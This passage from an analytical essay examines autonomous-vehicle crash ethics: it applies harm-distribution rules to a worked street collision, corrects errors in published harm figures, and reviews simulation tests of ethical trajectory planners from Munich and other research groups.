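| Hit the wall | 12.64 | 0 | 1.57 | 14.21 | 12.64 |

All three collisions count as severe because their velocity differences exceed the danger thresholds, which are 7.78 m/s for a frontal collision and 6.94 m/s for a pedestrian. The differences are 23.1 m/s for the oncoming car, 14.1 m/s for the child and 14.2 m/s for the wall.

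### The choices at 15 m/s

Evans and colleagues work through only their two moral profiles, but the same figures are enough to apply the other rules:

| Rule | Deciding comparison | The car hits |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse altruism | Occupants' harm: 2.46 against 7.02 and 12.64 | Pedestrian |
| Threshold egoism | Only the wall spares both the child and the oncoming car | Wall |
| Lowest total harm | 14.21 against 16.71 and 23.71 | Wall |
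| Smallest largest harm | 12.57 against 12.64 and 15.12 | Pedestrian |
| Variance rule | 665 against 805 and 856 | Pedestrian |
| Strict priority | The child's harm ties at 1.57, then the oncoming car's: 0 against 15.12 | Wall |

Three rules send the car into the child and three send it into the wall. Under strict priority, the choice depends on who ranks second, because both swerves are equally good for the child. If the software instead broke the tie in favour of the car's own occupants, it would compare 7.02 with 12.64 and hit the oncoming car, even though that car's passengers rank higher.

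Under the rule that minimises the largest harm, the car hits the child, because the child's harm would be 12.57 and the occupants' would be 12.64. A pedestrian weight of just 1.01 raises the child's figure to 12.70 and reverses the choice. The ranking can therefore change who gets hit even if the designer gives it almost no weight.

The last two steps of the Rawlsian rule in Evans and colleagues' 2023 chapter conflict here. Going straight on puts only the child above the danger threshold, and hitting the wall puts only the occupants above it. The car hits the child if it minimises the largest harm, but hits the wall if it follows the ranking.

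The total favours the wall by a wider margin, 2.50, but this depends on giving each vehicle one score however many people are in it. Three people are in the BMW and two in the Citroën. If the software counts each person, the totals become:

- **Oncoming car:** 3 × 7.02 + 2 × 15.12 + 1.57 = 52.87
- **Pedestrian:** 3 × 2.46 + 2 × 1.68 + 12.57 = 23.31
- **Wall:** 3 × 12.64 + 0 + 1.57 = 39.49

A utilitarian rule that counts every person now has the car hit the child rather than the wall. To make it hit the wall instead, a designer would have to give the pedestrian a weight of about 2.5.

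### Why the altruistic profile hits the child

Despite its name, the altruism profile runs over the child, the highest-ranked person on the street. The profile allows injury to passengers for other people's sake only while the passengers' own risk is below the danger threshold. The paper classes every collision at 15 m/s as severe, so the software ignores the ranking and minimises the occupants' expected harm. Going straight on does this best because the child's body barely slows the car, and the result would be the same if pedestrians ranked last.

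The published pseudocode leads to the same collision in a different way. It tests the change in the BMW's own velocity, which is 14.2 m/s for the wall, about 7.9 m/s for the Citroën and zero for the child. The first two are above the frontal threshold of 7.78 m/s, so it discards those manoeuvres. It then carries out the step meant to protect the highest-ranked road user, the child, but the only manoeuvre left is the one that hits the child.

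The software rules out the collision with the Citroën by a margin of just over 0.1 m/s. If the BMW were travelling slightly slower, the software would keep that collision on its list and choose it, because it would reduce the child's expected harm from 12.57 to 1.57.

A designer could change the profile so that it falls back on the ranking when every collision is severe. The car would then hit the wall, but the passengers would lose the protection from severe harm that the profile is meant to provide.

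### The same street at half the speed

Evans and colleagues repeat the example with both cars travelling at 7.5 m/s (27 km/h):

| Manoeuvre | Velocity difference | Occupants | Oncoming car | Pedestrian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the oncoming car | 14.87 m/s | 4.08 | 9.76 | 0.56 | 14.40 |
| Hit the pedestrian | 5.63 m/s | 1.12 | 1.08 | 4.51 | 6.71 |
| Hit the wall | 6.07 m/s | 4.86 | 0 | 0.56 | 5.42 |

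Hitting either the child or the wall is now below the danger threshold, and the two profiles swap choices. Under risk-averse altruism, the car hits the wall, because this doesn't put the occupants at severe risk and reduces the child's expected harm from 4.51 to 0.56. Under threshold egoism, it hits the child, because nobody ranked above the occupants faces severe harm and the occupants' own expected harm falls from 4.86 to 1.12. The paper's prose is a better guide to these choices than its two tables, because its references to their highlighted figures are reversed.

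Minimizing total harm still sends the car into the wall. Minimizing the largest harm to any one person still sends it into the child, because the largest harm is then 4.51 rather than 4.86. At 15 m/s, the ranking could save the child as a last resort, but here the software can keep everyone below the threshold, so it never reaches that step and the car hits the child despite the child's top rank.

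For someone who wants pedestrians to come first, this is backwards. The ranking has an effect only at 15 m/s, even though protecting the child harms the occupants much less at 7.5 m/s. A designer could correct this by applying valence weights when comparing the largest harms, and a pedestrian weight of 1.1 would be enough.

The pseudocode gives a different answer from the paper's prose at this speed. The BMW's velocity changes by only 5.1 m/s when it hits the Citroën, so the software keeps that manoeuvre as an option. The two swerves tie at 0.56 for the child, so the software chooses the one with less expected harm to the BMW's occupants. That harm is 4.08 from hitting the Citroën and 4.86 from hitting the wall, so the car hits the Citroën. This spares its occupants 0.78 units of expected harm but imposes 9.76 on people who rank above them.

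The egoistic profile's choice depends heavily on the speed above which a collision with a pedestrian counts as severe. The BMW hits the child at about 20.3 km/h, which is below the paper's threshold of 25 km/h but just above the roughly 20 km/h that Jurewicz and colleagues suggest. With their threshold, the collision would count as severe and the car would hit the wall instead.

There is some reason to prefer the lower figure. Evans and colleagues compare the speed at impact with a threshold taken from *Is 30 km/h a ‘safe’ speed?* (Kröyer, 2015). But Kröyer related injuries at Swedish accident sites to the mean speed of traffic there, which tends to be higher than the impact speed because drivers often brake before they hit someone.

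### An error in the probabilities

The published table uses two different probabilities for the same collision, which can have only one. According to the paper, manoeuvres at either end of the car's range, such as the two swerves, have a 90% chance of working because they can miss in only one direction. The Citroën's expected harm is calculated with that 90% (0.9 × 16.80 = 15.12), but the occupants' expected harm is calculated with 80% (0.8 × 8.77 ≈ 7.02).

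With 0.9 throughout, the occupants' expected harm rises to 7.89 for the oncoming car and 14.22 for the wall. The figures for going straight on do not change.

| Rule | Margin as published | Corrected margin | The car hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse altruism | 4.56 | 5.43 | Pedestrian |
| Lowest total harm | 2.50 | 0.92 | Wall |
| Smallest largest harm | 0.07 | 1.65 | Pedestrian |

These choices all stay the same, as does threshold egoism's. The choice that looked like a near tie, with largest harms of 12.57 and 12.64, is now fairly clear. The pedestrian's weight would now have to be about 1.14 to reverse it.

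The corrected figures make the total more sensitive to the weight given to the occupants. With the published figures, a designer who counted each vehicle once would have to give the occupants a weight of about 1.25 before the car hit the child instead of the wall, but with the corrected figures 1.08 is enough. A manufacturer could therefore reverse the outcome by favouring its own passengers so slightly that the preference might be mistaken for rounding.

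The correction reverses the choice under one other rule, which adds the squares of the harms. The published figures give 162 for the wall and 167 for the child, so the car hits the wall. The corrected figures give 205 and 167, so it hits the child. At 7.5 m/s, the correction changes none of the choices described above.

### How little the child's fragility counts

A more serious problem is that the harm scores rate an unprotected child and a belted adult in a large SUV as almost equally vulnerable. The child is hit at 14.1 m/s and has a harm of 15.71, while the occupants hit the wall at 14.2 m/s and have a harm of 15.80. Dividing harm by velocity gives a vulnerability factor of about 1.11 in both cases.

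Under the paper's formula for this factor, 1.11 corresponds to a 10% risk of severe injury. That is the risk at the danger threshold, but the BMW hits the child at about twice the threshold speed.

The published harms fit a simpler rule, in which the factor is 1.11 for anyone whose own velocity changes by more than the threshold and 1 for everyone else. The collision between the two cars at 7.5 m/s can be used to check this, because their velocity changes must add up to the closing speed of 14.87 m/s. They do if the harms are divided by 1 for the BMW and 1.11 for the Citroën: 5.10 + 10.85 ÷ 1.11 is about 14.87. If this is how the researchers calculated the scores, the factor does not keep rising with the risk of injury, although their definition requires it to.

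Crash data show a much larger difference between people inside and outside cars. *Safe speeds* (Lübbe, Wu and Jeppsson, 2022) uses German crashes to estimate the closing speed at which someone who collides with the front of a car has a 10% risk of serious injury. That speed is 112 km/h for car drivers, 48 km/h for motorcyclists, 44 km/h for cyclists and 29 km/h for pedestrians. When two equally heavy cars collide head-on at a closing speed of 112 km/h, each changes velocity by 56 km/h. The BMW's occupants change velocity by 51 km/h when they hit the wall, so on these figures their risk would be a little under 10%. The child is also hit at about 51 km/h, far above the 29 km/h figure for pedestrians.

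Monfort and Mueller's injury formula gives a rough idea of the child's risk. For an adult of average age struck at 51 km/h, the chance of serious or fatal injury is about 43% if the vehicle's front is as high as a typical car's, and about 83% if as high as a typical pickup truck's. An SUV such as the X5 probably falls in between. Monfort and Mueller left out pedestrians under 16, so neither figure is a proper estimate for a child.

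Even the lower figure, a 43% risk, changes the result. It gives a vulnerability factor of about 1.75, which raises the child's expected harm from 12.57 to about 20. This is more than the occupants' expected harm of 14.22 from hitting the wall, so the rule that minimises the largest harm now sends the car into the wall even without a ranking. In this case, a "pedestrians first" ranking mostly makes up for a poor measure of injury.

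This correction leaves the occupants' factor at 1.11. The car would go back to hitting the child only if the wall exposed the occupants to a risk of serious injury above about 35%. Lübbe and colleagues' figures suggest a much lower risk, but those figures are for drivers who hit other cars, and one of the BMW's passengers is a child. Jurewicz and colleagues estimate that the risk in a frontal crash reaches 10% at a velocity change of only 28 km/h, half of Lübbe and colleagues' figure, so a risk above 35% is possible.

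The disagreement between these two sources matters even more for risk-averse altruism. With a frontal threshold of 28 km/h, hitting the wall at 51 km/h counts as severe, so the car runs over the child. With a threshold of 56 km/h, neither swerve counts as severe for the occupants, so the car avoids the child, and the pseudocode's tie-break would then send it into the Citroën.

### Removing age

If the manufacturer removes age from the ranking to comply with European law, the child still ranks first because they are a pedestrian, and the people in the two cars share the next class down.

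Most of the results at 15 m/s stay the same because the rules that minimize total harm or the largest harm don't use the ranking, and neither does the variance rule. Risk-averse altruism doesn't use it either when every collision is severe.

Threshold egoism is the exception. Only the child pedestrian now ranks above the occupants, so the software has to protect the child from severe harm but no longer has to protect the people in the Citroën. Both swerves meet this condition, so the software chooses the one that is better for the occupants. Their expected harm is 7.02 if the car hits the Citroën and 12.64 if it hits the wall, or 7.89 and 14.22 after the correction. The car therefore hits the Citroën and imposes an expected harm of 15.12 on the people inside it. A change that designers would make to prevent discrimination thus shifts harm from the car's passengers to strangers.

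Under strict priority, the outcome depends on how the software ranks the two groups of passengers. If it ranks them equally and protects whichever group would be worse off, it compares the Citroën's 15.12 with the BMW occupants' 12.64, and the car hits the wall. The corrected figure of 14.22 gives the same result. If it ranks the larger group higher, the BMW's three occupants take priority over the Citroën's two, and the car hits the Citroën.

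At 7.5 m/s, removing age changes neither profile's choice. The altruistic car still hits the wall and the egoistic car still hits the child.

### Checking the outcomes against the European rule

The European Commission's 2022 regulation says that protecting the lives of people outside the vehicle must not be subordinate to protecting the lives of those inside. These are the results at 15 m/s without age, using the paper's own harm scores:

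| Rule | The car hits | Position of people outside |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse altruism | Pedestrian | Below the occupants |
| Threshold egoism | Oncoming car | Pedestrian above, oncoming car below |
| Lowest total harm | Wall | Equal |
| Smallest largest harm | Pedestrian | Equal |
| Strict priority, passengers treated as equals | Wall | Pedestrian above, oncoming car equal |

A collision at this speed can be fatal. Monfort and Mueller estimate that an adult pedestrian hit at about 50 km/h has a 10% chance of dying. Risk-averse altruism fails the test because the software considers only harm to the occupants when every collision is severe.

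Threshold egoism passes with the original ranking, which sends the car into the wall, but that ranking breaks the separate rule against weighting people by personal characteristics. Removing age from the ranking fixes this, but threshold egoism then fails, because the car hits the people in the Citroën, who are also outside the automated vehicle, when doing so is better for its own occupants. A manufacturer could comply with both rules by putting everyone outside the vehicle in one class above the occupants, which would send the car back into the wall.

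The rule that minimises the largest harm also makes the car hit the child, but it is easier to defend than altruism because the software gives everyone's harm the same weight. Two cars could therefore hit the same child at the same speed, and only one might have broken the rule. The other car's manufacturer would still have to explain how it followed the regulation's instruction to take vulnerability into account, because a harm score that gives a child on foot the same factor as a belted adult hardly does so.

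At 7.5 m/s, the egoistic car hits the child to protect its occupants from a minor collision. The risk of death is small but not zero, though the car's manufacturer might argue that no life is at risk. Monfort and Mueller's formula gives an adult of average age about a 0.2% chance of dying at 20 km/h. The occupants, belted into a large car that hits a wall at 22 km/h, would probably face a smaller chance. The car would therefore put the child's life in greater danger to spare its passengers an injury that is unlikely to be serious.

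## Testing a ranked planner and finding its failures

The street example tests each rule on a single collision, and small corrections to the figures can change whom the car hits. To learn what a ranking would do over years of driving, engineers have to run it through thousands of different situations and record who gets hurt. They use simulations because forced choices are too rare on real roads to study and too dangerous to stage.

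### What a fair test needs

To measure the effect of a ranking, a tester needs two planners that differ only in the ranking and drive through the same scenarios. If the ranked planner also predicts pedestrians' movements better, it may injure fewer of them for that reason alone. The unranked planner should still try to reduce everyone's risk. Otherwise the tester will credit the ranking with an improvement that any attempt to reduce risk would have produced.

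Testers should record harm separately for the car's occupants, people in other vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. A ranking shifts harm between these groups, so a single total can hide most of its effect. Evans and colleagues also intend their method as a tool for judging whether society would accept a car's decisions. To use it that way, testers would have to show people the harm to each group as well as individual crashes.

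The rare scenarios in which someone is in danger need a separate check. In the rest, both planners drive much the same way, so an average over all scenarios barely reflects the ranking's effect.

### The Munich planner

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich ran an early test of this kind. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a planner that aims to distribute risk fairly among road users. A journal published the work in February 2023. The planner goes through four steps:

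1. It generates many possible paths and estimates every road user's risk on each one. Risk here means expected harm, with each harm scored from 0 to 1.
2. It sorts the paths by how acceptable they are. A path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk stays available only if there is nothing better.
3. It calculates a cost for each of the most acceptable paths.
4. It starts along the path with the lowest cost, then plans again a moment later.

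In ordinary driving, the cost covers risk, comfort and progress towards the destination. When no acceptable path is left, it covers only risk. The maximum acceptable risk is one of the planner's five ethical principles, and the other four determine the risk cost:

- Keep the average risk to all road users low.
- Keep the differences between their risks small.
- Keep the largest possible harm to anyone small, however unlikely it is.
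- Give less weight to the risk of people who are responsible for the danger, for example because they broke a traffic rule.

None of these principles puts pedestrians first. The planner protects them mainly through its harm scores, which use a separate injury curve for people who aren't inside a vehicle. The responsibility principle also assigns motor vehicles a small share of responsibility because of their mass, however well their drivers behave.

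Programmers who copy the 2022 formulas for the responsibility principle can introduce an error. The formulas average everyone's risk but subtract the responsibility discounts without averaging them. With five road users, each person's risk counts for a fifth, so a discount of a half would leave the person held responsible with a weight of minus 0.3. Together, those two parts of the formula would then favor trajectories that endanger that person. Geisslinger and colleagues intended to prevent this, and dividing the discounts by the number of road users would do so. A tester can catch such errors by raising one person's risk, keeping everything else the same and checking that the planner rates the trajectory as worse.

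### Who was hurt in the Munich simulations

The team ran its planners through 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of recorded and invented traffic situations. Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, gives the harm from all the simulated collisions. The "ethical" planner in these results combines average risk, equality and largest harm, with weights of 0.53, 0.12 and 0.35 taken from a survey. The "selfish" planner considers only the automated car's own risk, and the baseline ignores risk. Subtracting the harm to vulnerable road users from the harm to everyone outside the car gives the figures for other vehicles:

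| Planner | Automated car | Other vehicles | Vulnerable road users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12.30 | 8.63 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.16 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Ethical | 9.48 | 4.23 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Average risk only | 9.32 | 4.00 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 4.61 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Largest harm only | 16.26 | 6.55 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

The ethical planner, which did not rank road users, caused 56% less harm to vulnerable road users than the selfish planner and 81% less than the baseline. The planner that only minimised average risk protected them almost as well and caused the least total harm. A ranked planner would therefore have to outperform strong unranked planners, and comparing it only with the baseline would make it look far better than it is.

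Geisslinger concludes that the ethical planner shifts harm from vulnerable road users to the automated car, compared with the selfish planner. But harm to other vehicles also rose, by 1.07, about twice the 0.51 increase for the automated car. A tester who compared only people inside the car with people outside it would have missed the increase for people in other vehicles.

The planner based only on equality caused the least harm to vulnerable road users. Compared with minimising average risk, it spared them 0.69 units of harm but imposed 6.03 units on everyone else. Preferring it to minimising average risk would mean giving vulnerable road users almost nine times the weight of other people. The planner based only on the largest harm did badly for every group, probably because it does not account for how likely each harm is.

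These figures come from few serious collisions. One collision can add at most 1 to a group's harm, so the 3.41 for vulnerable road users could come from as few as four collisions and the 1.50 from two. In the 2022 paper, where the principles had equal weights, the selfish and ethical planners caused similar accident harm to other road users. The scenarios are also much harder than normal traffic, so nobody can convert the results into injuries per mile. In a 2023 competition, the winning planners solved 36% of CommonRoad scenarios in one phase and 50% in another.

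*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* reports two objections that Kirchmair and Paulo raised in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (2023): the Munich team took some principles out of context, and the principles can conflict. The harm figures support the second objection, since pursuing equality alone raised total harm by more than a third compared with minimising average risk.

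Geisslinger also measured how far apart the car's positions would be after two seconds under the different principles. The paths were often similar, but in some scenarios the average gap was more than 10 metres. Testers could similarly run the planner with and without the ranking and examine the scenarios where the car's position differs greatly.

### Planning from everyone's perspective

The Munich planner estimates risk using only the automated car's own predictions. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, published in February 2026, Tolksdorf and colleagues argue that a planner should also consider how well other people can predict what the automated car will do, and their planner estimates this. For example, a car overtaking through another driver's blind spot may calculate that it has enough room, but the other driver cannot see it coming and may move into its path.

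The team tested three versions. The egoistic version minimises the automated car's risk, the altruistic version minimises the risk to everyone else, and the collective version minimises the average of the two. The team ran them through 683 scenarios, of which 547 were at T-junctions, 71 involved merging and 65 came from recorded traffic on an American highway. Because nobody yet has a good model of what other road users expect a car to do, the team tried low, moderate and high levels of uncertainty.

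Compared with the egoistic version, the collective version reduced each other road user's risk by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the automated car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7%. At a T-junction, for example, the egoistic car turned in front of an approaching vehicle, while the other two versions waited for it to pass.

The altruistic version comes closest of the three to always putting people outside the car first, and it had the highest overall risk. It put the automated car in much more danger without consistently making other people much safer than the collective version did. At T-junctions with high uncertainty, it covered 11% less distance than the egoistic version and was closer on average to the nearest road user. These results count against giving the occupants no weight, even for someone who cares mainly about people outside.

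The study does not show what a "pedestrians first" ranking would do, because the planner gives everyone outside the car equal weight and the results do not separate pedestrians from people in vehicles. The team also judged each version by the planner's own estimates of risk, not by injuries in simulated crashes. If those estimates are wrong, the planner will choose the wrong paths and still get a good score.

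### A planner that penalises hitting pedestrians more

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, come closer to giving vulnerable road users extra weight. Their planner, EthicAR, learns by trial and error in a simulator, losing 10 points for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. A separate limit on how much danger it may create treats everyone equally.

The planner also loses 15 points for leaving the road, so under this scoring, hitting a pedestrian is no worse than leaving the road. A designer who added a ranking would need to check it against every other penalty in the software, including those that have nothing to do with people.

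Li and Okhrin trained EthicAR on 1,300 traffic scenarios recorded in American cities and tested it on 75 new ones. These are the average risks with the strictest limit on danger:

| Version | Risk to the automated car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| No risk cost | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Selfish | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Ethical | 0.029 | 0.071 |

Here the ethical version was safer for the occupants too. This result is not very stable, because the selfish version had the lower risk to its own car under the loosest limit. It also does not measure the effect of the higher penalty for hitting pedestrians and cyclists, because every version used it. To measure that, Li and Okhrin would have to train another version that lost the same number of points for hitting anyone. They say designers could easily add weights for vulnerable road users to the risk cost, but they did not test this.

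Their check on rare cases is more useful. They looked for moments when a collision was less than two seconds away and the risk to others was above 0.25. The ethical version had three isolated cases, far fewer than the version with no risk cost. Dangerous moments were so rare during training that the planner exceeded its risk limit unless the team made the software replay them more often. A planner that learned a ranking from ordinary driving could have the same problem, because it would almost never encounter a situation in which the ranking mattered.

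### What companies disclose

University researchers built all of these planners. Geisslinger wrote in 2023 that neither industry nor research had yet provided algorithms that combined the technical and ethical requirements. That is an outsider's view of published work, so it cannot show what companies' private software does.

Mercedes-Benz's denial after von Hugo's remark, nuTonomy's published rulebooks and Waymo's crash figures also do not establish whether any company uses a priority ranking.

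A company could also favour one group without calling it a ranking, as with the penalties of 10 and 15 points. A regulator could check for this by running the company's software in pairs of scenarios that are identical except for one road user. If the car puts its occupants at more risk to protect a pedestrian than to protect a driver who faces the same injury, the software ranks pedestrians above drivers.

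### A person in the wrong class

A ranking depends on the car recognising what kind of road user it has detected. Someone wheeling a bicycle may look like a pedestrian in one camera image and a cyclist in the next. If the car changes its manoeuvre when only the label has changed, and not the person's position or speed, that is a sign of trouble.

Misclassifying a road user can also lead an unranked planner to the wrong choice, because the label affects the injury estimate. A ranking makes this worse because it can add a second error against the same person. If the software classifies a motorcyclist as a car, it will underestimate the rider's injuries and may also put the rider in a lower class.

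One remedy is to adjust the weight for the software's uncertainty. Suppose pedestrians have a weight of 2 and cyclists 1.5. If the software assigns a 55% probability that someone is a pedestrian and 45% that they are a cyclist, it can use a weight of 1.775. If the percentages swap, the weight falls only to 1.725. Under strict priority, the same small change could move the person from the top class to the next one down. Putting pedestrians and cyclists in a single class would remove the problem for this pair.

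The planners' tests did not measure how much harm such mistakes cause. Li and Okhrin assume that the car's perception is reliable, and Geisslinger and colleagues model only uncertainty about where people will go. A tester could measure this harm by deliberately mislabelling a small share of road users and comparing the extra harm with and without the ranking.

### Switching between manoeuvres

Even if the car identifies every road user correctly, it still has to predict where they will go. It may rate a pedestrian at the kerb as likely to step out, then as unlikely a tenth of a second later. If swerving and staying straight are almost equally good options, the car may begin to swerve, straighten up and then swerve again, losing time and grip that either manoeuvre needed. Testers can spot this failure by looking for repeated reversals within one emergency.

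In one merging scenario tested by Tolksdorf and colleagues, the car accelerated into a narrow gap when it assumed that others could easily predict its movements, but slowed down and merged into a larger gap further back when it assumed moderate or high uncertainty. The team's prediction software also often forecast physically impossible movements, so the team replaced a forecast with a simpler one whenever the acceleration was too high. The study is evidence that predictions can change the choice between runs, but it did not count reversals within a run.

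Designers can make the car keep to its current manoeuvre unless another is better by a clear margin, for instance if it cuts expected harm by at least a fifth. If the margin is too large, the car will continue with its plan after a pedestrian really has changed direction. Testers could set the margin by repeating each scenario with slightly different sensor errors and looking for the value that leads to the least harm.

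### Second crashes

A manoeuvre can protect the highest-ranked road user and still increase total expected harm. Suppose swerving reduces a pedestrian's expected harm from 0.40 to 0.05, but has a 50% chance of forcing another driver off course and into a cyclist, whose harm would be 0.80. The swerve adds 0.40 to the cyclist's expected harm, so the total rises from 0.40 to 0.45. A planner that includes only the car's own collisions in its calculation would count the swerve as a success.

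Neither of the CommonRoad studies could detect this. In the Munich simulations, other road users follow fixed paths whatever the automated car does, and an accident ends the scenario. Tolksdorf and colleagues also use road users who do not react, and they leave out the risk of those road users colliding with each other. The argument that these planners could lead to second crashes is sound, but the danger has not been measured.

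To measure it, a tester would need simulated drivers who brake and swerve in response to the car, and a simulation that keeps running for several seconds after the first collision or near miss. The tester would then check whether crashes that do not involve the automated car increase. If they do, the planner should account for other people's likely reactions when evaluating a swerve, and stay in its lane when it cannot estimate those reactions.

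### Stepping out in front of cars

Geisslinger and colleagues mention the worry that pedestrians will step out in front of automated cars because they know the cars will stop. Their responsibility principle is partly meant to discourage this by giving less weight to the risk to people who break traffic rules. They did not test whether it would work, and left it out of their simulations because the simulated road users never react to the car and so cannot learn to exploit it.

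Few people are likely to exploit a ranking that applies only to unavoidable collisions, since they would have to risk being hit. They can already exploit a car that brakes reliably, whether or not it uses a ranking. The risk of exploitation is greater if valence weights also apply in ordinary driving, because people would then see every day that cars give way to them. If this were happening, more people would step out in front of automated cars than in front of other cars on the same street, and the difference would grow over time.

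Giving these pedestrians less protection in a crash is a poor remedy. Few of them would know about the rule, and the car may be unable to tell who was reckless. Better crossings and lower speeds would reduce the problem without making anyone's injuries worse.

### The same rule in thousands of cars

Human drivers react to emergencies in different ways, so they do not always harm the same kind of road user. Cars with the same software will make the same choice every time. Suppose 1,000 emergencies a year force a choice between hitting a pedestrian and hitting a cyclist, and either would suffer equal harm. If human drivers hit each about equally often, they will hit about 500 pedestrians and 500 cyclists. If every car ranks pedestrians' safety above cyclists', the cars will hit 1,000 cyclists.

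The number of people hurt is the same, and the manufacturer could defend each decision on its own merits. A court examining one crash would see that the car had followed its rule, and might never consider that cyclists as a group were bearing all the harm. The helmet case raises the same worry, because cars that always minimised injury would keep hitting the riders who wore helmets.

The Munich results provide some evidence that small differences add up in this way. Geisslinger found that the selfish and ethical planners' paths hardly differed within a scenario, yet over 2,000 scenarios one planner caused more than twice as much harm to vulnerable road users as the other. These results come from a simulation with few collisions, and they do not show what happens in a real fleet.

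To detect such a shift, a regulator would need to know each group's injuries per kilometre travelled, since a group may suffer more injuries simply because it has grown. The European Commission's expert group wants automated vehicles to reduce inequalities in these rates, but Robinson, Smyth and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical considerations and moral implications of autonomous vehicles and unavoidable collisions*, would apply this goal only to normal driving. They argue that applying it in an unavoidable collision could punish people for choosing a safer form of transport.

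Under this restriction, the regulator could still act in many ways, such as requiring wider passing distances or lower speeds. In the forced choices, a lottery between people with equal claims would bring the numbers back to about 500 each. The regulator could also refuse to approve software that made any group less safe than it is with human drivers.

### Braking in lane without a ranking

Most of these failures are less likely if the car brakes as hard as it can, stays in its lane and ranks nobody. Hölzer and Lawlor defend versions of this rule on moral grounds, but it also has practical advantages. The car does not need to distinguish pedestrians from cyclists, and it cannot switch between swerves. Other drivers can predict what it will do, and an inspector can easily check whether it followed the rule.

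Hard braking can still cause a second crash if the driver behind is too close. It may also encourage people to step into the road, because it makes the car's response completely predictable.

Braking can also come too late. In the street example, the child is only about 3 metres ahead, but a car braking at 8 m/s² from 15 m/s needs about 14 metres to stop, even ignoring any delay before the brakes take effect. The car would still hit the child at more than 13 m/s.

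Robinson and colleagues object that only braking "is in itself a policy", which people must be able to defend. They ask whether it would be right for a car to hit a child in the road when it could have swerved into a wall. This objection is convincing at a speed where hitting the wall would only bruise the occupants.

The rule can also disadvantage the occupants. In another of Robinson and colleagues' examples, a human driver swerves into the automated car's lane, and staying there protects people in the next lane and on the pavement at the occupants' expense. Which group bears the harm depends on who happens to be in front of the car.

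A designer could keep most of the rule's advantages by making braking the default and allowing a swerve only when the other path is clear, or when only the car's occupants would be at risk and their injuries would be minor. The car would then avoid the child at low speed without ranking a cyclist against a pedestrian. It would still need good injury estimates and a limit on what counts as minor, so the problems of measuring harm would remain.

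Any test of a ranking should also include a planner that simply brakes in its lane. The Munich team, Tolksdorf and colleagues, and Li and Okhrin compared their planners with selfish ones or ones that took less account of risk, but not with one that simply brakes. Their results therefore don't estimate how many more injuries a ranking would prevent than hard braking alone.
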